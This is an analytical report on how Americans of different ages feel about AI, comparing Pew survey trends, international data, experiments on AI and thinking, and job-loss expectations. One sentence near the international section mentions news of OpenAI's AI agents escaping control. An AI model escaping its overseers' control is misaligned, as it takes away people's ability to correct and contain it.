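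The best evidence on compulsory AI use at work comes from a medical-device company in China, studied by Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) in *When Less Is More*. The company gave about 5,000 employees an internal AI assistant in March 2025, but only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then ordered everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay for repeated failure. Another 31.2% of employees first used the assistant in April, and 9.1% in May.

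Much of this use was for show. Among employees who used the assistant, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220, and queries surged toward the end of each month. Gong and colleagues had access to the queries and found that 31% were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

After employees complained that the target took too much time, the company halved it to 100. Some branches switched in July and others later or not at all, so the researchers could compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut the number of queries by about 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the decline. Sales per salesperson rose by 7%, probably because people no longer wasted time filling a quota.

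The order got many people to try AI, but it made the number of queries a poor guide to how useful they found it. A survey of how often these employees used AI would have found that they were regular users. The study recorded behavior, not opinions, so it cannot show whether the quota made anyone warier of AI in general.

Shakil, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing*, collected 1,894 survey responses on AI use and opinions from first-year computing students in one University of Auckland course between 2024 and 2026. Most of the students were at the university's usual entry age. In the first two years they could choose whether to use AI for two short essays, and between 59% and 69% did. In 2026, 93% used it, when the course expected students to write a draft on their own, ask an AI tool to refine it, and reject any suggestion that changed their argument.

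| Opinion among students who used AI for the first essay | 2024 (optional) | 2025 (optional) | 2026 (expected) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the AI's output | 7.9% | 22% | 22% |
| Intended to use AI again | 41% | 30% | 49% |
| Thought AI improved their essay | 64% | 59% | 77% |

Students did not think worse of AI when they were expected to use it. The 2026 figures are more striking because they include many students who would presumably have avoided AI if it had been optional, and whose opinions should have lowered the averages. But each year had different students, and in 2026 the essay topics changed and more students used chatbots other than ChatGPT. Unlike the Chinese employees with a monthly quota, the students also had detailed guidance and the right to reject the AI's suggestions. And a student can appreciate help with an essay but still worry about how AI will affect everyday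 life.

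## Concern and excitement by age, 2021 to 2026

Pew has asked about general concern over AI six times since November 2021. Concern jumped in every age group between late 2022 and the summer of 2023. Since then it has risen further among adults under 30, fallen among people aged 50 to 64, and changed little in the other two groups.

### What the question asks

The question begins, "Overall, would you say the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI)", and ends, "in daily life makes you feel". Pew Research Center (2026) published this wording alongside the August analysis. Pew varies the order of "more excited than concerned" and "more concerned than excited" so that neither benefits from its position, and always puts "equally concerned and excited" last. There is no "not sure" option, and about 1% of people give no answer.

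The question measures which of two feelings is stronger, but not how strong they are. Someone who is slightly uneasy about AI and has no enthusiasm for it would answer "more concerned than excited", and so would someone who expects AI to ruin their life. "Equally concerned and excited" covers both people with strong feelings each way and people who hardly care. The share of an age group that is more concerned than excited could therefore rise by several points because many people's feelings shifted just enough to change their answer. And people who were already mainly concerned could become much more worried without affecting the result.

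People who are mainly concerned about AI may still want to use it. In June 2025, Pew Research Center found that 50% of adults were mainly concerned, but 73% were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks. These shares add up to 123%, so at least 23% of adults, or nearly half of those mainly concerned, were in both groups. The concern question was about the *increased* use of AI, so someone happy with the AI they already use may still dislike how fast it is spreading. In the same survey, 61% of adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55% in 2024.

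Pew reworded the question once, in 2022. Concern among all adults barely changed that year, and no age group moved by more than two points. The 2021 version explained that AI programs learn tasks people usually do, such as recognizing speech or pictures, before asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs". Those examples sound fairly harmless, so they may have made people feel better about AI. The rise in concern among under-30s is slightly larger measured from 2022 than from 2021.

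Pew also began interviewing some people by telephone after June 2024. Before that, everyone answered online, and Pew supplied tablets and data plans to adults without internet at home. Too few people choose the telephone for this to explain the large changes since then.

### How concern changed in each age group

McClain and Park give the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited:

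| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | All adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | 37% |
| December 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 52% |
| August 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 50% |
| June 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 52% |
| Change, 2021 to 2026 (points) | +24 | +17 | +6 | +16 | +15 |

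In the age groups 30 and over, most or all of the increase in concern came in less than eight months, between December 2022 and early August 2023. Concern rose by 14 points among people aged 30 to 49, by 16 points in each of the two older groups, and by 13 points among under-30s. The December survey took place about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so many people probably answered it before they had heard much about chatbots. Most of the change came from people with mixed feelings. The share of all adults who were equally concerned and excited fell by ten points, while the share who were mainly excited fell by five.

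After 2023, concern rose by 13 points among under-30s and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. These changes largely cancel out, so concern among all adults has stayed between 50% and 52%.

Young adults' concern, which McClain and Park write "continues to climb", has risen unevenly. It jumped in 2023, fell three points in 2024, which could easily be chance, and then rose eight points in each of the next two surveys. Two-thirds of the increase since 2021 came after August 2024, by which time concern among older people had stopped rising.

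McClain and Park don't discuss the fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64, though it is almost as large. Concern in this group fell by three, four and then five points in successive surveys. Each of these changes is close to what chance could produce, but the total fall of 12 points over three years is far larger. The share who were mainly excited barely changed, from 7% in 2023 to 8% in 2026, while the share who were equally concerned and excited, or didn't answer, rose from 34% to 45%.

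### The fall in excitement

The share who were more excited than concerned has fallen in every age group:

| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | All adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 25% | 21% | 13% | 11% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 19% | 18% | 14% | 10% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 17% | 13% | 7% | 4% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 19% | 14% | 7% | 4% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 14% | 15% | 7% | 4% | 10% |
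| June 2026 | 11% | 12% | 8% | 4% | 9% |
| Change, 2021 to 2026 (points) | −14 | −9 | −5 | −7 | −9 |

In 2021, 31% of adults under 30 were mainly concerned about AI and 25% were mainly excited. By 2026, 55% were mainly concerned and 11% were mainly excited, while the share who felt both equally or didn't answer had fallen by about ten points. Excitement had less room to fall among people 65 and over, only 11% of whom were mainly excited in 2021. That share has been 4% since 2023.

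Under-30s have changed the most, but people 65 and over have been the most concerned in all six surveys. Their lead over under-30s in 2026 could be due to chance. The only group clearly less concerned than under-30s is people aged 50 to 64, who are eight points lower.

The oldest and youngest adults differ more clearly when excitement is taken into account. Subtracting the share who are mainly excited from the share who are mainly concerned gives a balance for each group:

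| Concerned minus excited (points) | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 6 | 13 | 28 | 32 |
| 2023 | 25 | 35 | 52 | 57 |
| 2026 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 55 |

In 2026 the balance was 11 points higher among people 65 and over than among under-30s. The margin of error on a balance is

margin = 1.96 × √((c + e − (c − e)²) ÷ n)

where c is the share who are mainly concerned, e is the share who are mainly excited, and n is the effective sample size. This gives about 6.5 points for under-30s and 4.5 points for people 65 and over, and therefore about eight points for the difference between them. The oldest adults are probably still the most negative about AI on this question, mainly because so few of them are excited about it. But the balance among under-30s has shifted by 38 points since 2021, compared with 26, 11 and 23 points in the older groups.

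### Age, calendar year and birth cohort

Changes like these can have three kinds of causes. An age effect comes from a person's stage of life, such as looking for a first job or being retired. A year effect comes from events that reach everyone at about the same time, such as the release of ChatGPT. A cohort effect comes from when people were born and stays with them as they get older. For example, people who were at school when chatbots appeared might always see AI differently from people who first used one at 45.

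Age alone does not explain the results from both years. In 2021 concern was higher in each older group, which is consistent with people growing warier of new technology as they age. But the under-30s of 2026 answered quite differently from the under-30s of 2021, and in 2026 concern falls with age from the youngest group to the 50-to-64 group, then rises sharply.

The jump in 2023 looks like a year effect, because all four groups moved in the same direction by similar amounts, in too short a time for many people to change age group. A simple year effect can't explain the changes after 2024, when concern rose among under-30s and fell among people aged 50 to 64. The same events could still be responsible if they affected the groups differently. For example, news that companies are hiring fewer beginners matters more to a 22-year-old than to a 60-year-old.

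A cohort effect would change an age group's responses as people enter and leave the group. The 2021 and 2026 surveys were about 4.6 years apart, and the youngest group spans 12 years of age. If each year of age contains about the same number of people, roughly 39% of the 2021 group had turned 30 by June 2026, and the same share of the 2026 group was under 18 in 2021.

Suppose that the 61% who stayed in the group had not changed their minds, and that 31% of them were still mainly concerned. The share of newcomers who were concerned, x, would then have to satisfy

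0.613 × 31% + 0.387 × x = 55%

which makes x about 93%. Even if the true figure for 2026 were 50%, at the bottom of its margin of error, about 80% of the newcomers would have to be mainly concerned. That is hard to believe. Only 26% of the teenagers Pew surveyed in late 2025 expected AI to harm society. That was a different question, and most of those teenagers were too young to be in the 2026 adult survey, but people only slightly older are unlikely to be almost unanimous.

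The calculation assumes that the people who stayed in the age group were as concerned in 2021 as the group as a whole. If the 18-to-25-year-olds of 2021 were more concerned than those in their late 20s, fewer of the newcomers would have to be concerned. For instance, if 36% of those who stayed were concerned in 2021, about 85% of the newcomers would still have to be concerned.

The argument is stronger for the period from August 2024 to June 2026, which was short enough that only about 15% of the group changed. If the people who turned 30 were as concerned as the rest of the group, and those who stayed did not change their minds, concern could have risen from 39% to only about 48%, even if every newcomer was mainly concerned. It rose to 55%, so many people who were under 30 throughout that period must have become more concerned.

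Turnover also explains little of the fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64. About 19% of the group's members were replaced between the 2023 and 2026 surveys. If the people who turned 50 were as concerned as the 30-to-49 group had been in 2023 (48%), this turnover would lower concern from 59% to about 57%. The other ten points of the fall must come mostly from people changing their minds.

### What repeated surveys cannot settle

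These calculations show that many people changed their minds, but not how many. An eight-point rise in concern could mean that 8% of a group became mainly concerned and nobody moved the other way, or that 20% became mainly concerned and 12% stopped being so. Some members of the American Trends Panel have presumably answered the question more than once, which would let Pew track individuals, but McClain and Park compare only group percentages.

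Even following individuals would not fully separate the three effects, because age, year and birth year are tied together:

age = year of the survey − year of birth

If concern rose by five points a year at every age, there would be more than one possible explanation. The calendar year could add five points for everyone, whatever their age or birth year. Or the calendar year could have no effect, while each year of age adds five points and each later year of birth adds another five. In that second case, everyone in any one survey would be equally concerned, because a person who is a year older gains five points for age and loses five for being born a year earlier. The following year, everyone would be a year older and concern would be five points higher. Both explanations predict the same answers from every person in every year, so researchers can't choose between them by collecting more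 data of this kind. They have to make an assumption from outside the data, for example that one of the effects is zero.

Aging and the replacement of birth cohorts are both gradual, so neither would be likely to produce a 14-point jump in less than eight months. It is harder to tell whether today's under-30s will stay as concerned as they are now. If their concern comes from their stage of life, it should fade as they settle into jobs and homes, and the next group of young adults should become concerned in turn. If it belongs to their birth cohort, they should carry it into the 30-to-49 group as they turn 30. Concern in that group did rise from 48% to 51% between 2025 and 2026, but a change that small could be due to chance. The group also spans 20 years, so people who were under 30 will take a long time to make up most of it.

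### Age differences in other countries

Results from other countries can help show whether being young itself makes people wary of AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers to the concern question in 25 countries. Pew and its partners interviewed 28,333 adults outside the US between January and April 2025, and the American figures come from the June 2025 survey. The age groups are wider than in Pew's US reports, and the youngest is 18 to 34.

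In 19 countries, people aged 50 and over were significantly more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned:

| Country | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50 and over | Oldest minus youngest (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greece | 18% | 45% | 59% | 41 |
| Brazil | 32% | 52% | 60% | 28 |
| Argentina | 25% | 43% | 51% | 26 |
| Italy | 34% | 41% | 58% | 24 |
| Japan | 14% | 16% | 38% | 24 |
| Spain | 24% | 41% | 45% | 21 |
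| Poland | 24% | 35% | 44% | 20 |
| Mexico | 25% | 38% | 43% | 18 |
| France | 25% | 31% | 42% | 17 |
| Hungary | 23% | 28% | 40% | 17 |
| Australia | 42% | 43% | 57% | 15 |
| Canada | 36% | 37% | 51% | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 35% | 46% | 15 |
| Netherlands | 26% | 23% | 41% | 15 |
| Germany | 20% | 23% | 35% | 15 |
| Israel | 14% | 20% | 29% | 15 |
| Sweden | 24% | 26% | 36% | 12 |
| South Africa | 26% | 32% | 35% | 9 |
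| United States | 47% | 48% | 54% | 7 |

In the other six countries (India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea and Turkey), the difference was too small to be significant. Young adults were not clearly more concerned than older adults in any country, so being young does not by itself seem to make people wary of AI.

The American age gap is the smallest in the table because young Americans are unusually concerned. At 47%, they are the most concerned young adults in the 19 countries, 22 points above the median of 25% for their age group. Older Americans, at 54%, are ten points above the median for older adults, but less concerned than older people in Brazil, Greece, Italy and Australia.

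By June 2026 the gap between Americans under 30 and those 50 and over had probably closed. Averaging the figures for ages 50 to 64 and 65 and over gives about 53% for the older group, compared with 55% for under-30s. This average is approximate, but the same method gives 54% for 2025, which matches Pew's own figure.

Comparisons between countries are less exact than comparisons within one. In ten of the 19 countries, including Greece, Brazil and Italy, older people were less likely to answer the question. Pew includes people who don't answer in the total, which lowers the share who are concerned, so the true age gaps there may be wider. Most countries used telephone or face-to-face interviews, while the US and Australia used panels that mostly answer online. Young adults were most likely to be concerned in those two countries, and people may be franker about their worries online than with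 an interviewer. The method is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since Canadians under 35, who answered by telephone, had the third-highest level of concern.

Hearing more about AI does not seem to make young people warier. Among people under 35, 77% in Japan, 73% in France and 72% in Germany had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 60% in the US, but only 14% to 25% of under-35s in those three countries were mainly concerned. Poushter and colleagues found that in many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited. In Israel, 54% of under-35s had heard a lot, and 46% of under-35s were mainly excited, compared with 15% of people over 50.

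Awareness of AI and concern about it rose together among young Americans for a time. The share of under-30s who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% in 2022 to 62% in June 2025. It was no higher in February 2026, but concern in the group kept rising over the year to June 2026.

Pew extended its international survey to 37 countries in 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern about AI has grown in some of them. Concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. The share of young people who are concerned is also rising in many places, according to *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (Horváth, 2026), a Hungarian news article on the results. Concern has grown in Hungary as well, where only 23% of adults under 35 were mainly concerned in 2025.

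If young adults are becoming more concerned in many countries at once, American events alone are unlikely to explain it. But the causes may differ between countries, and young people could still be less concerned than older people if their concern started at a low level. The survey covered more than 42,000 people between early February and mid-May 2026. Horváth points out that this was before news that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped control made the dangers of AI a bigger public issue.

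Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern across the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. In Pew's 2025 survey, "more excited than concerned" was not the most common answer in any country. The two results are compatible, because a person can expect AI to do good overall and still feel more concerned than excited about its spread in daily life. Gallup also found high levels of worry in Western countries, much as Pew did in high-income ones.

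## What each age group expects AI to do to society, to them and to their abilities

Adults under 30 are more likely than people 65 and over to predict that AI will do harm, though they are no more concerned about it. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those 65 and over. Young chatbot users were also the most likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity.

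### Feeling concerned and predicting harm

The concern question is about how people feel now, while the impact questions are about what they expect to happen. Answers to the impact questions range from "very positive" to "very negative", with "equally positive and negative" in the middle. People can also answer "not sure", which is not an option for the concern question.

People can be more concerned than excited about AI without predicting that it will do harm. Someone might think AI will probably do good but worry about a one-in-ten chance of disaster, or worry because they don't know what AI will do. Others may expect AI to harm society but feel little concern, because the harm seems far off or because they enjoy using AI today.

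The gap between the share mainly concerned about AI and the share expecting it to harm society is widest among people 65 and over. In June 2026, 59% of them were mainly concerned, but only 35% had predicted harm to society in February. Unless many changed their minds between the surveys, at least 24% were concerned without predicting harm. The same subtraction gives at least 12% of people aged 30 to 49, 9% of those aged 50 to 64, and 7% of under-30s.

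A prediction about AI's overall impact can also hide mixed expectations. In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked people to rate AI's risks and benefits for society separately, and 57% rated the risks as high and 25% rated the benefits as high, including 15% who rated both as high. People who expect great benefits and great harms might answer the impact questions with "equally positive and negative", and so might people who expect little of either.

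### Effects on society and on oneself

Gottfried and colleagues give the full set of answers for each age group:

| Expected impact over the next 20 years | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | All adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On society: negative | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% | 40% |
| On society: equally positive and negative | 30% | 32% | 31% | 29% | 31% |
| On society: positive | 14% | 17% | 18% | 15% | 16% |
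| On society: not sure | 8% | 12% | 12% | 21% | 13% |
| On them personally: negative | 37% | 30% | 28% | 28% | 31% |
| On them personally: equally positive and negative | 30% | 26% | 28% | 23% | 27% |
| On them personally: positive | 20% | 26% | 24% | 17% | 23% |
| On them personally: not sure | 12% | 17% | 19% | 29% | 19% |

People under 30 were more likely than every older group to predict that AI would harm society, by nine to 13 percentage points, and that it would harm them personally, by seven to nine points. In this survey, a gap of about five points between under-30s and another group is statistically significant. The three older groups hardly differed from one another.

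Few people of any age expected AI to be good for society. Similar shares of under-30s and people 65 and over expected a positive impact, and similar shares expected an equal mix of good and bad. Compared with under-30s, the share of the oldest group predicting harm was 13 points lower, and the share who were not sure was 13 points higher.

The age groups differed more in how hopeful they were about AI's effect on their own lives. About a quarter of people aged 30 to 64 expected AI to be good for them, compared with 20% of under-30s and 17% of people 65 and over. People aged 30 to 49 use chatbots about as much as under-30s do, but they were almost as likely to expect AI to be good for them (26%) as bad (30%).

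People in every age group were less pessimistic about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on society. Among under-30s the difference was 11 points, so at least 11% of them thought AI would be bad for society but not for them. These young adults may feel able to protect themselves. In June 2025, 42% of under-30s said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, compared with 74% of people 65 and over. Young adults were still more likely than older people to expect AI to harm them.

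Predictions of harm were often strong. Half of the adults who expected a negative impact on society, or 20% of all adults, chose "very negative", while 4% of adults chose "very positive". For personal impact, 12% chose "very negative" and 6% "very positive". Gottfried and colleagues give this split only for adults as a whole, so the strength of young people's pessimism is unknown.

Differences in income, gender or politics are unlikely to explain the age gap. Gottfried and colleagues also divided adults by these characteristics, by race and ethnicity, and by how much they had heard about AI, and no group was as pessimistic as under-30s. Women, White adults and Democrats came closest, with 43% of each group expecting AI to harm society and 33% expecting it to harm them personally. Among income groups, middle-income adults were the most pessimistic about society, at 42%, so income differences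 would not be expected to produce the 48% found among under-30s. Race and ethnicity should have made young adults less pessimistic, because a smaller share of them are White, and Hispanic, Black and Asian adults were all less likely than White adults to predict harm to society.

### How "not sure" answers affect the comparison

A person who is not sure cannot also be counted as expecting harm. An age group with many unsure people will therefore tend to have a lower share predicting harm, even if those with an opinion are just as pessimistic as everyone else. To compare only the people who gave a view, one can divide by their share of the group:

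share among those with a view = negative share ÷ (100% − "not sure" share)

For people 65 and over, this is 35 ÷ 79, or 44%.

| Expect a negative impact | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On society, share of everyone | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| On society, share of those with a view | 52% | 44% | 43% | 44% |
| On them personally, share of everyone | 37% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
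| On them personally, share of those with a view | 42% | 36% | 35% | 39% |

When people who were unsure are left out, under-30s are still eight or nine points more likely than each older group to predict that AI will harm society. These gaps are clear even though the smaller number of respondents means a gap between under-30s and an older group now has to be about 5.5 points to be clear. The slight decline with age among the older groups disappears.

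The results for personal impact change more. The gap between under-30s and people 65 and over falls from nine points to about three, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Under-30s are still clearly more pessimistic than people aged 50 to 64, and probably more so than people aged 30 to 49, where the gap is about six points. Among people with a view on how AI will affect them, young adults are less unusual than the published figures suggest, because those 65 and over are nearly as pessimistic.

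The recalculation assumes that people who were not sure would have answered like the rest of their age group if Pew had pressed them. That may be wrong, but the error would have to be large to change the result for society. If unsure under-30s answered like their peers, the two age groups would be level only if about 82% of unsure people aged 65 and over expected AI to harm society, nearly twice the share among older people who gave a view. For personal impact, the groups would be level if about 48% of unsure older people expected harm.

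"Not sure" can also be a sensible answer that doesn't conceal an opinion. The personal question covers 20 years, which an 80-year-old may not live through, so they have good reason to be unsure how AI will affect them. For a 25-year-old, the same years cover much of a career and possibly raising children.

Older people have also heard less about AI, but this explains only a little of their uncertainty about its effect on society. Among adults who had heard a lot about AI, 8% were unsure, compared with 16% of those who had heard a little and half of those who had heard nothing. If people who had heard the same amount were equally likely to be unsure at every age, about 12% of under-30s and 15% of people 65 and over would have been unsure, but the actual figures were 8% and 21%.

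By the same calculation, 39% of both age groups would expect harm to society. Adults who had heard a lot about AI were about as likely to predict harm (39%) as those who had heard a little (41%), and more likely to predict benefit (20% versus 13%). Young adults' pessimism therefore doesn't seem to come from having heard more about AI.

Teenagers are more hopeful than young adults, and uncertainty does not explain this difference either. In the autumn 2025 survey by McClain and colleagues, 8% of teenagers were unsure how AI would affect society and 17% were unsure how it would affect them. Among teenagers with a view, 28% expected AI to harm society and 18% expected it to harm them, roughly half the shares among adults under 30.

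### Whether AI is advancing too quickly

Young adults are about as likely as older adults to say AI is advancing too quickly. Between 61% and 65% of every age group said so, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Among all adults, 19% thought the pace was about right, 16% were not sure and 2% thought it was too slow.

Many people who think AI is moving too fast do not predict that it will be bad for society. At least 26% of people 65 and over must be in this group, since at least 61% thought the pace was too fast and 35% predicted harm. The minimum for under-30s is 13%. A person might expect AI to do good eventually but want more time for schools, employers and lawmakers to adjust.

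The answers on speed resemble those on the concern question. Young adults differ more in what they predict than in how uneasy they are.

In Pew Research Center's June 2025 survey, 26% of adults under 30 said people had made AI out to be a bigger deal than it really is, compared with 17% of those 65 and over. So young adults' predictions of harm do not seem to come from a belief that AI is especially powerful. Some may expect damage from a technology they find overrated, for instance because it fills the internet with poor writing and pictures.

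### Chatbots and users' own creativity

In February, Pew also asked chatbot users whether chatbots help or hurt "how creative you are". Gottfried and colleagues report the answers as shares of all adults in each age group. Among under-30s, 25% said chatbots help their creativity and 20% said they hurt it. The figures were 27% and 14% for ages 30 to 49, 20% and 7% for ages 50 to 64, and 10% and 2% for those 65 and over.

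Those percentages include people who never use chatbots, which lowers the figures most for people 65 and over. Among users alone, the shares are roughly:

| Chatbot users who say chatbots | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help their creativity | 38% | 44% | 48% | 43% |
| Neither help nor hurt it | 30% | 33% | 36% | 48% |
| Hurt their creativity | 30% | 23% | 17% | 9% |

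Older people who use chatbots are at least as positive about chatbots' effect on them as younger users are, although the published figure of 10% looks low because it includes non-users. Under-30s are ten times as likely as people 65 and over to report harm among all adults, and a little over three times as likely among users. The seven-point gap in reported harm between users under 30 and those aged 30 to 49 is also probably real, since its margin of error is between five and six points.

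McClain and Park say young adults are as likely to report that chatbots hurt their creativity as that chatbots help it. Among users under 30, "help" leads by eight points, but that is within the margin of error of almost nine points.

These answers are more informative than general predictions because users are judging their own experience. Three in ten young users believe chatbots have already harmed them, and they still use them. But users can be wrong about the effect, since they don't know how creative they would have been without a chatbot. The answers also leave out people who gave up chatbots because they noticed harm. The few older people who use chatbots may be unusually keen on them, while many young adults may have started because their classmates and friends had.

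Gottfried and colleagues found that, of the five effects Pew asked about, only the effect on creativity differed much by age. Among chatbot users of all ages, 61% said chatbots help their productivity and 58% said chatbots help how informed they are, with about one in ten reporting harm in each case. Nearly three-quarters saw no effect on their happiness or on their relationships with other people. Young users were not much more negative than older ones about chatbots' effect on their relationships, although far more of them turn to chatbots for emotional support.

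### Predictions about other people's abilities

People are much more pessimistic about what AI will do to people in general. In June 2025, 61% of under-30s told Pew that increased use of AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those 65 and over. It would also make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, according to 58% of under-30s and 40% of the oldest group. Among under-30s, 57% were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people less able to do things on their own, compared with 46% of the oldest group.

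Older adults were more often unsure on these questions too, so the true difference in opinion about creativity is probably smaller than 19 points. Among all adults, 16% were not sure about creativity. If uncertainty varied with age as it did on the February question about society, about 10% of under-30s and 26% of people 65 and over would have been unsure. By this rough estimate, 68% of the younger group and 57% of the older group would have predicted harm among those with a view, a gap of about 11 points.

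Adults as a whole were less worried about AI's effect on decision-making and problem-solving than on creativity and relationships. Half or more thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively (53%) and forming relationships (50%), while 40% said this of making difficult decisions and 38% of solving problems. For problem-solving, 29% expected an improvement. Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025), based on a survey with SSRS, found the same pattern, with majorities seeing AI as bad for creative thinking and relationships and opinions more balanced on problem-solving and decisions.

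Pew asked people who rated AI's risks as high to explain why in their own words. The most common reason was the loss of human abilities and connections, which 27% mentioned, ahead of inaccurate information (18%), difficulty controlling AI (17%) and its use for crime or other bad purposes (11%).

In every age group for which Pew published both figures, the share of adults who expected AI to harm people was much larger than the share of chatbot users who said it had harmed them. Among under-30s, 61% expected AI to make people less creative, but only 30% of chatbot users said it had made them less creative. Among people 65 and over, the figures were 42% and 9%. Across all ages, half of adults expected AI to hurt relationships, while 15% of chatbot users said chatbots had hurt theirs.

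The surveys were eight months apart and used different questions, but the differences are too large to dismiss. People may be imagining damage that takes years to appear, or thinking of children who grow up with AI. They may also be judging other people's self-control more harshly than their own.

### Tests of whether AI weakens thinking

Surveys that link AI use to weaker thinking cannot show which causes which. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 666 people in which heavier AI users scored lower on a self-assessment of critical thinking, but people who already disliked effortful thinking may have used AI more. The report also cites a study in which doctors became worse at detecting tumors unaided after three months with AI support. It describes research on the question as being at an early stage. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research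 on AI and human skills, notes that the study of doctors was observational, covered one specialty and did not involve generative AI.

Randomized experiments are better evidence, because chance decides who gets AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them, with a total of 1,222 participants. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the others had no help. The AI already had each solution, so participants could ask it for the answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

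People who had used the AI solved 57% of these final problems and skipped 20%, while those who never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems or failed an attention check, which removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it. The comparison was not quite fair, because people who were bad at fractions could reach three correct answers with the AI's help.

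Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone on easy fractions beforehand. Of the 585 people they analyzed, those who had worked with AI solved 71% of the final problems and the others solved 77%. This difference was about a third as large as in the first experiment, but still unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in skipped problems (10% against 7%) was no longer clear.

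How people used the AI seemed to matter. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while the 27% who mainly asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The groups had done similarly well on the first test. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start. Participants also had little reason to try, since their pay did not depend on how many problems they solved.

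*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result for logic puzzles. People asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse after the help ended.

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite average effect in an experiment with 211 undergraduates, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave the students up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. They let a randomly chosen group use AI and supervised everyone in person. All the students then took a test without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

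Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50%, and graders rated their unaided essays more highly. About 70% of those allowed to use AI did so. If being allowed to use AI made no difference to students who didn't use it, the gain for those who did was about ten points at first and between five and six points a week later.

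The two experiments differed in ways that could explain the conflict. Contractor and Reyes told students that their task was to learn and paid them based on their performance. Most of the students who used AI worked with it, typically asking it to explain concepts, and only 9% mainly had it do the work for them. That 9% submitted better essays in the first session, but not a week later, when they wrote without AI. This result is only rough because the group was so small, and, as in the fraction experiments, students chose how to use AI.

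These experiments give young adults some reason to worry about relying on chatbots for answers, but they don't support the idea that using chatbots makes people worse at thinking in general. Liu and colleagues measured effects after 10 to 15 minutes of use, and Contractor and Reyes followed students for a week, so neither study can show what years of daily use would do. Solving fractions is also a poor test of creativity.

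There is less evidence on creativity. *Epitome* (2025), which describes a platform for running experiments with AI, repeated an earlier story-writing study with 31 writers. AI made individual writers more creative, especially those who had been less creative without it. The earlier study also found that stories written with AI were less varied as a group. If both findings hold, AI could help a person write a better story while making stories in general more alike, and both the users who say it helps them and the people who predict a loss of creativity could be partly right.

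Other experiments give mixed support to that idea. In *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough* (2025), groups that brainstormed with AI produced fewer human ideas than groups without it, and the quality did not change significantly. But Contractor and Reyes found that essays by students with access to AI were no more alike than those by students without it.

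## Expected job losses and the job market young adults face

Nearly three in four adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the US. News reports on the August analysis, such as Bloomberg's *Young Americans become more hostile to AI, fearing job losses*, linked young adults' growing wariness to this fear. But people aged 30 to 49 are just as likely to expect job losses and less likely to predict that AI will harm society, so that expectation alone cannot explain why the two groups differ. They might differ because more young adults are just starting their careers. In the jobs AI could affect most, employment has fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 since late 2022 but grown among workers in their late 30s and 40s.

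### The jobs question

In June 2026, 71% of all adults told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs, the same as in 2024. The share who thought AI would not make much difference fell from 14% to 10%, and the share who were unsure fell from 16% to 14%. The table gives McClain and Park's results by age, alongside the change in general concern about AI over the same period.

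| Age group | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | Change (points) | Change in share mainly concerned about AI (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 | +4 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 | −9 |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 | 0 |
| All adults | 64% | 71% | +7 | +1 |

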